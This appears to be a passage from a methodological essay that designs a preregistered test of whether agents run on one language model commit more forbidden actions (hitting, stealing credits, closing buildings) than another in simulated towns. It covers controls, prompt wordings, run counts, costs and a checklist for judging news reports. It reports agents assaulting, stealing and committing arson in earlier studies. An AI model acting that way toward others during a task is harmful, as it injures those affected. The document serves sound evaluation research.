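The team has not yet shown that the protocol helps anyone rebuild a simulation. The protocol also requires a full record only for the main kind of call, and a short inventory of the rest. More importantly, an experiment can be fully documented and still be bad. Researchers could fill in every field for a simulated town that gives agents an arson tool and rewards them for punching. They would still need the PIMMUR principles to look for planted behaviour, and a preregistration form like Vaccaro's to disclose their pilots.

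### A test of two models

Suppose a team wants to test whether agents running on model X commit more violations than agents running on model Y in a ten-agent town. Emergence World would be the natural place to run the test, but its engine is not public. Hyland-Wood and colleagues asked Emergence AI for it on 30 October 2026 and had received no response when they finished their paper, dated a month later. The team could instead adapt the town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt, since its code is public. That town is smaller than Emergence World, with 39 tools and one turn per agent in each simulated hour.

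The team registers the hypothesis that X agents will commit more violations per hour of agent life than Y agents under each of six wordings of the prompt. A violation is a successful use of any of three forbidden tools. The study measures violations per hour of life because dead agents can't commit them, so a raw total would make a town that died out early look peaceful.

The tools are named "hit_agent", "take_credits" and "close_building". Every prompt forbids all three in the same words, without hinting at which kinds of character might use them anyway, and doesn't name the agent's model. Both models get the same limits on tokens and tool calls per turn because, as Vaccaro points out, researchers can favour one condition by allowing it more reasoning.

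**The incentive to dominate.** Half the runs use a prompt that rewards physical dominance and includes job descriptions that recommend confrontation. The other half use a plain prompt without either. Removing only the reward would probably not be enough. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues switched off the effects of influence, crime fell in three pairs of runs and rose in three. Anchor, whose job was to manufacture conflict, committed 90% of the crimes in that study. The plain prompt gives Anchor only the job of mediating disputes.

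After the team registers the study, someone outside the team writes six wordings of each prompt, varying the layout and the order of the instructions. A second outsider checks that all six mean the same thing.

A credible study would run a control without interaction between agents. Each agent would live with nine scripted residents, which work, recharge and give stock replies but never retaliate. If X agents steal from these residents as often as from one another, their violations don't depend on living with other agents.

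The team needs pilot runs to find a town where violations are possible but not constant. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tried up to three levels of reward for crime and chose the lowest that gave at least ten crimes a day in a Grok town. This made sense for testing ways to prevent crime, but in a comparison of models it could tune the town to one model's weaknesses. The team should therefore adjust the town using a third model, following a rule written down beforehand.

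Software counts the violations. Two people then independently label a random sample of them as unprovoked, retaliatory or unclear, and check a sample of messages for threats and lies. The team doesn't tell them which model, prompt or character produced what they are reading. Because a model's style may reveal its identity, they also guess the model, and the team reports how often they were right.

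In a credible study, the harness reports every run to an outside register as the run starts, including pilots and runs that later crash. Hyland-Wood and colleagues come close to this by reporting all 79 of their main runs and 16 pilots. The team runs the conditions in random order over two separate weeks, so that a server fault or an unannounced update is less likely to affect only one condition. With the results, it releases the code, the prompts, the coders' labels and the full input and output of every call. Without these logs, others may be unable to examine the original behavior, because models get retired, as the original Grok model had been by the time Hyland-Wood's team rebuilt the Grok town.

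### How many runs, and at what price?

Six is the smallest number of wordings that can give a significant result at the usual 5% threshold. If the models don't really differ, each has an even chance of coming out ahead under any one wording, so one of them would lead under all six 3.1% of the time. With five wordings, the figure would be 6.3%. The test counts each wording as one observation, so a big difference under one wording can't make the result significant by itself.

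Each wording needs several runs because towns with identical setups can produce very different results. Under one set of rules, Hyland-Wood and colleagues counted 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes in five runs. Suppose an X town has more violations than a Y town in 80% of random pairs. With one run per model and wording, X would lead under all six wordings only 26% of the time. With five runs, the chance would be about 83%, assuming the difference is the same under every wording and the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve.

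With runs as uneven as those five, 80% means that a typical X town has about seven times as many violations as a typical Y town. Under another set of rules, the counts were 21, 68, 46, 67 and 65. With runs that steady, 1.8 times as many violations would be enough to reach 80%.

| Part of the study | Models × prompts × wordings × runs | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 2 × 2 × 6 × 5 | 120 |
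| Agents among scripted residents | 2 × 2 × 6 × 1 | 24 |
| Original tool names, such as "arson_building" | 2 × 1 × 6 × 1 | 12 |
| Pilots with a third model | | 10 |
| **Total** | | **166** |

One of Hyland-Wood's runs reached its $10 spending limit after 43 simulated hours, so the whole town cost about 23 cents per simulated hour, and a two-day run would cost about $11. If we allow $12 for each, the 166 runs would cost about $2,000. If X and Y were five times as expensive as that Grok model, the runs would cost about $9,500. Two coders working 20 hours each at $30 an hour would add $1,200. Programmers' time would probably cost more than any of these, even with borrowed code.

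### What the results would mean

The team tests the prompt with the incentive first, and tests the plain prompt only if X leads under all six wordings. This order keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 3.1%. The team also has to register the smallest difference that would matter, such as twice as many violations. Otherwise it could never refute the claim, because finding no difference may only mean that the runs were too noisy.

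| Result | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| X leads under all six wordings of both prompts | Supported, for these versions of the models in this town |
| X leads under all six only with the incentive | Narrowed to prompts that reward dominance |
| X clearly leads under some wordings and Y under others | No general claim about the models, because wording decides the result |
| X leads by as much among scripted residents | Supported, but the society of agents isn't the cause |
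| The confidence interval rules out twice as many violations | Refuted as a claim about a large difference |
| Y leads under all six wordings | Refuted, and probably reversed |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

The runs with the original tool names are too few for a firm conclusion, but they could still show whether a word like "arson" changes behaviour enough to justify a separate study.

To show that X is more dangerous in an office, the team would need more than the result in the first row. It would also have to repeat the comparison in a setting like the shared computing budget, where an agent can cancel a colleague's job, and then look for the same behaviour in records of real use.

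### The same test for $144

A laboratory with little money should keep the six wordings and cut almost everything else. Two models, one prompt, six wordings and two runs of each combination make 24 runs. If each run lasts one simulated day and costs $6, the total is $144. One day is short, but five agents in the original Grok town had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

This version can detect only a large difference. If X has more violations than Y in 90% of random pairs, the study has about an 81% chance of finding X ahead under all six wordings. At 80% of pairs, the chance falls to 47%. This version would still be a useful check on a gap like the one between Gemini's 683 crimes and Claude's zero.

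The laboratory should use the prompt with the incentive, because a plain prompt might produce no violations in either town. With the incentive, it could claim only that X agents break the rules more when a prompt rewards dominance, and it couldn't explain why. Even on a small budget, the laboratory should register the study, publish the list of runs and release the logs, because these steps cost almost nothing.

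### Is this too much to ask?

Cost is a serious objection when the behaviour takes weeks to develop. Akkil and colleagues built Emergence World because they believe the most important dynamics appear only over long periods. At 23 cents an hour, a 15-day run would cost about $84, and 24 such runs about $2,000. Longer memories and more tools would raise that price. But Akkil and colleagues report that their worlds visibly diverged within the first week, so shorter runs could test at least that part of their result.

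This standard would still allow exploration. A company could run one unusual simulated town and publish the log the next day, labeled as a single run. It would need to wait for more runs only before making a broader claim, and the wait could be short because the runs can be done in parallel.

Another objection is that any registered design is arbitrary, since the team could have picked six other wordings or a different town. Vaccaro answers that researchers can register a range of designs and a rule for combining the results. Using six wordings does this on a small scale. But all six are tested in the same town, so a second team should repeat the comparison in a different environment before anyone treats the difference as a general trait of the models.

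Getting anyone to do this is harder, because a company can get headlines without it. Vaccaro wants journals and conferences to at least ask whether a study was preregistered and, if it wasn't, make the researchers justify not doing so. Journals and conferences could also ask for the total number of runs, which researchers could report in one line.

### How to check a news report

Readers can't rerun a town, but they can usually find the original paper or company post and look for a few things.

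| What to look for | Where to find it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompts and list of tools | Appendix or code repository | The designers may have planted the behaviour |
| Who controlled the agents | Methods section, or the platform's rules | On a live platform, people may have written the posts |
| The number of runs, including unpublished ones | Methods section; be wary of "representative" | Treat the story as a single case |
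| Results with other wordings | A section on robustness or sensitivity | The result may belong to one prompt |
| What counts as a "crime", "lie" or "religion" | Definitions of the measures | Replace the word with the plain action |
| A comparison without the supposed cause | Results tables | Ignore the word "because" |
| A plan dated before the first run | Link to a public registry | Treat the finding as a hypothesis |
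| The logs themselves | Repository; check that the files are there | Nobody outside the team can check the counts |
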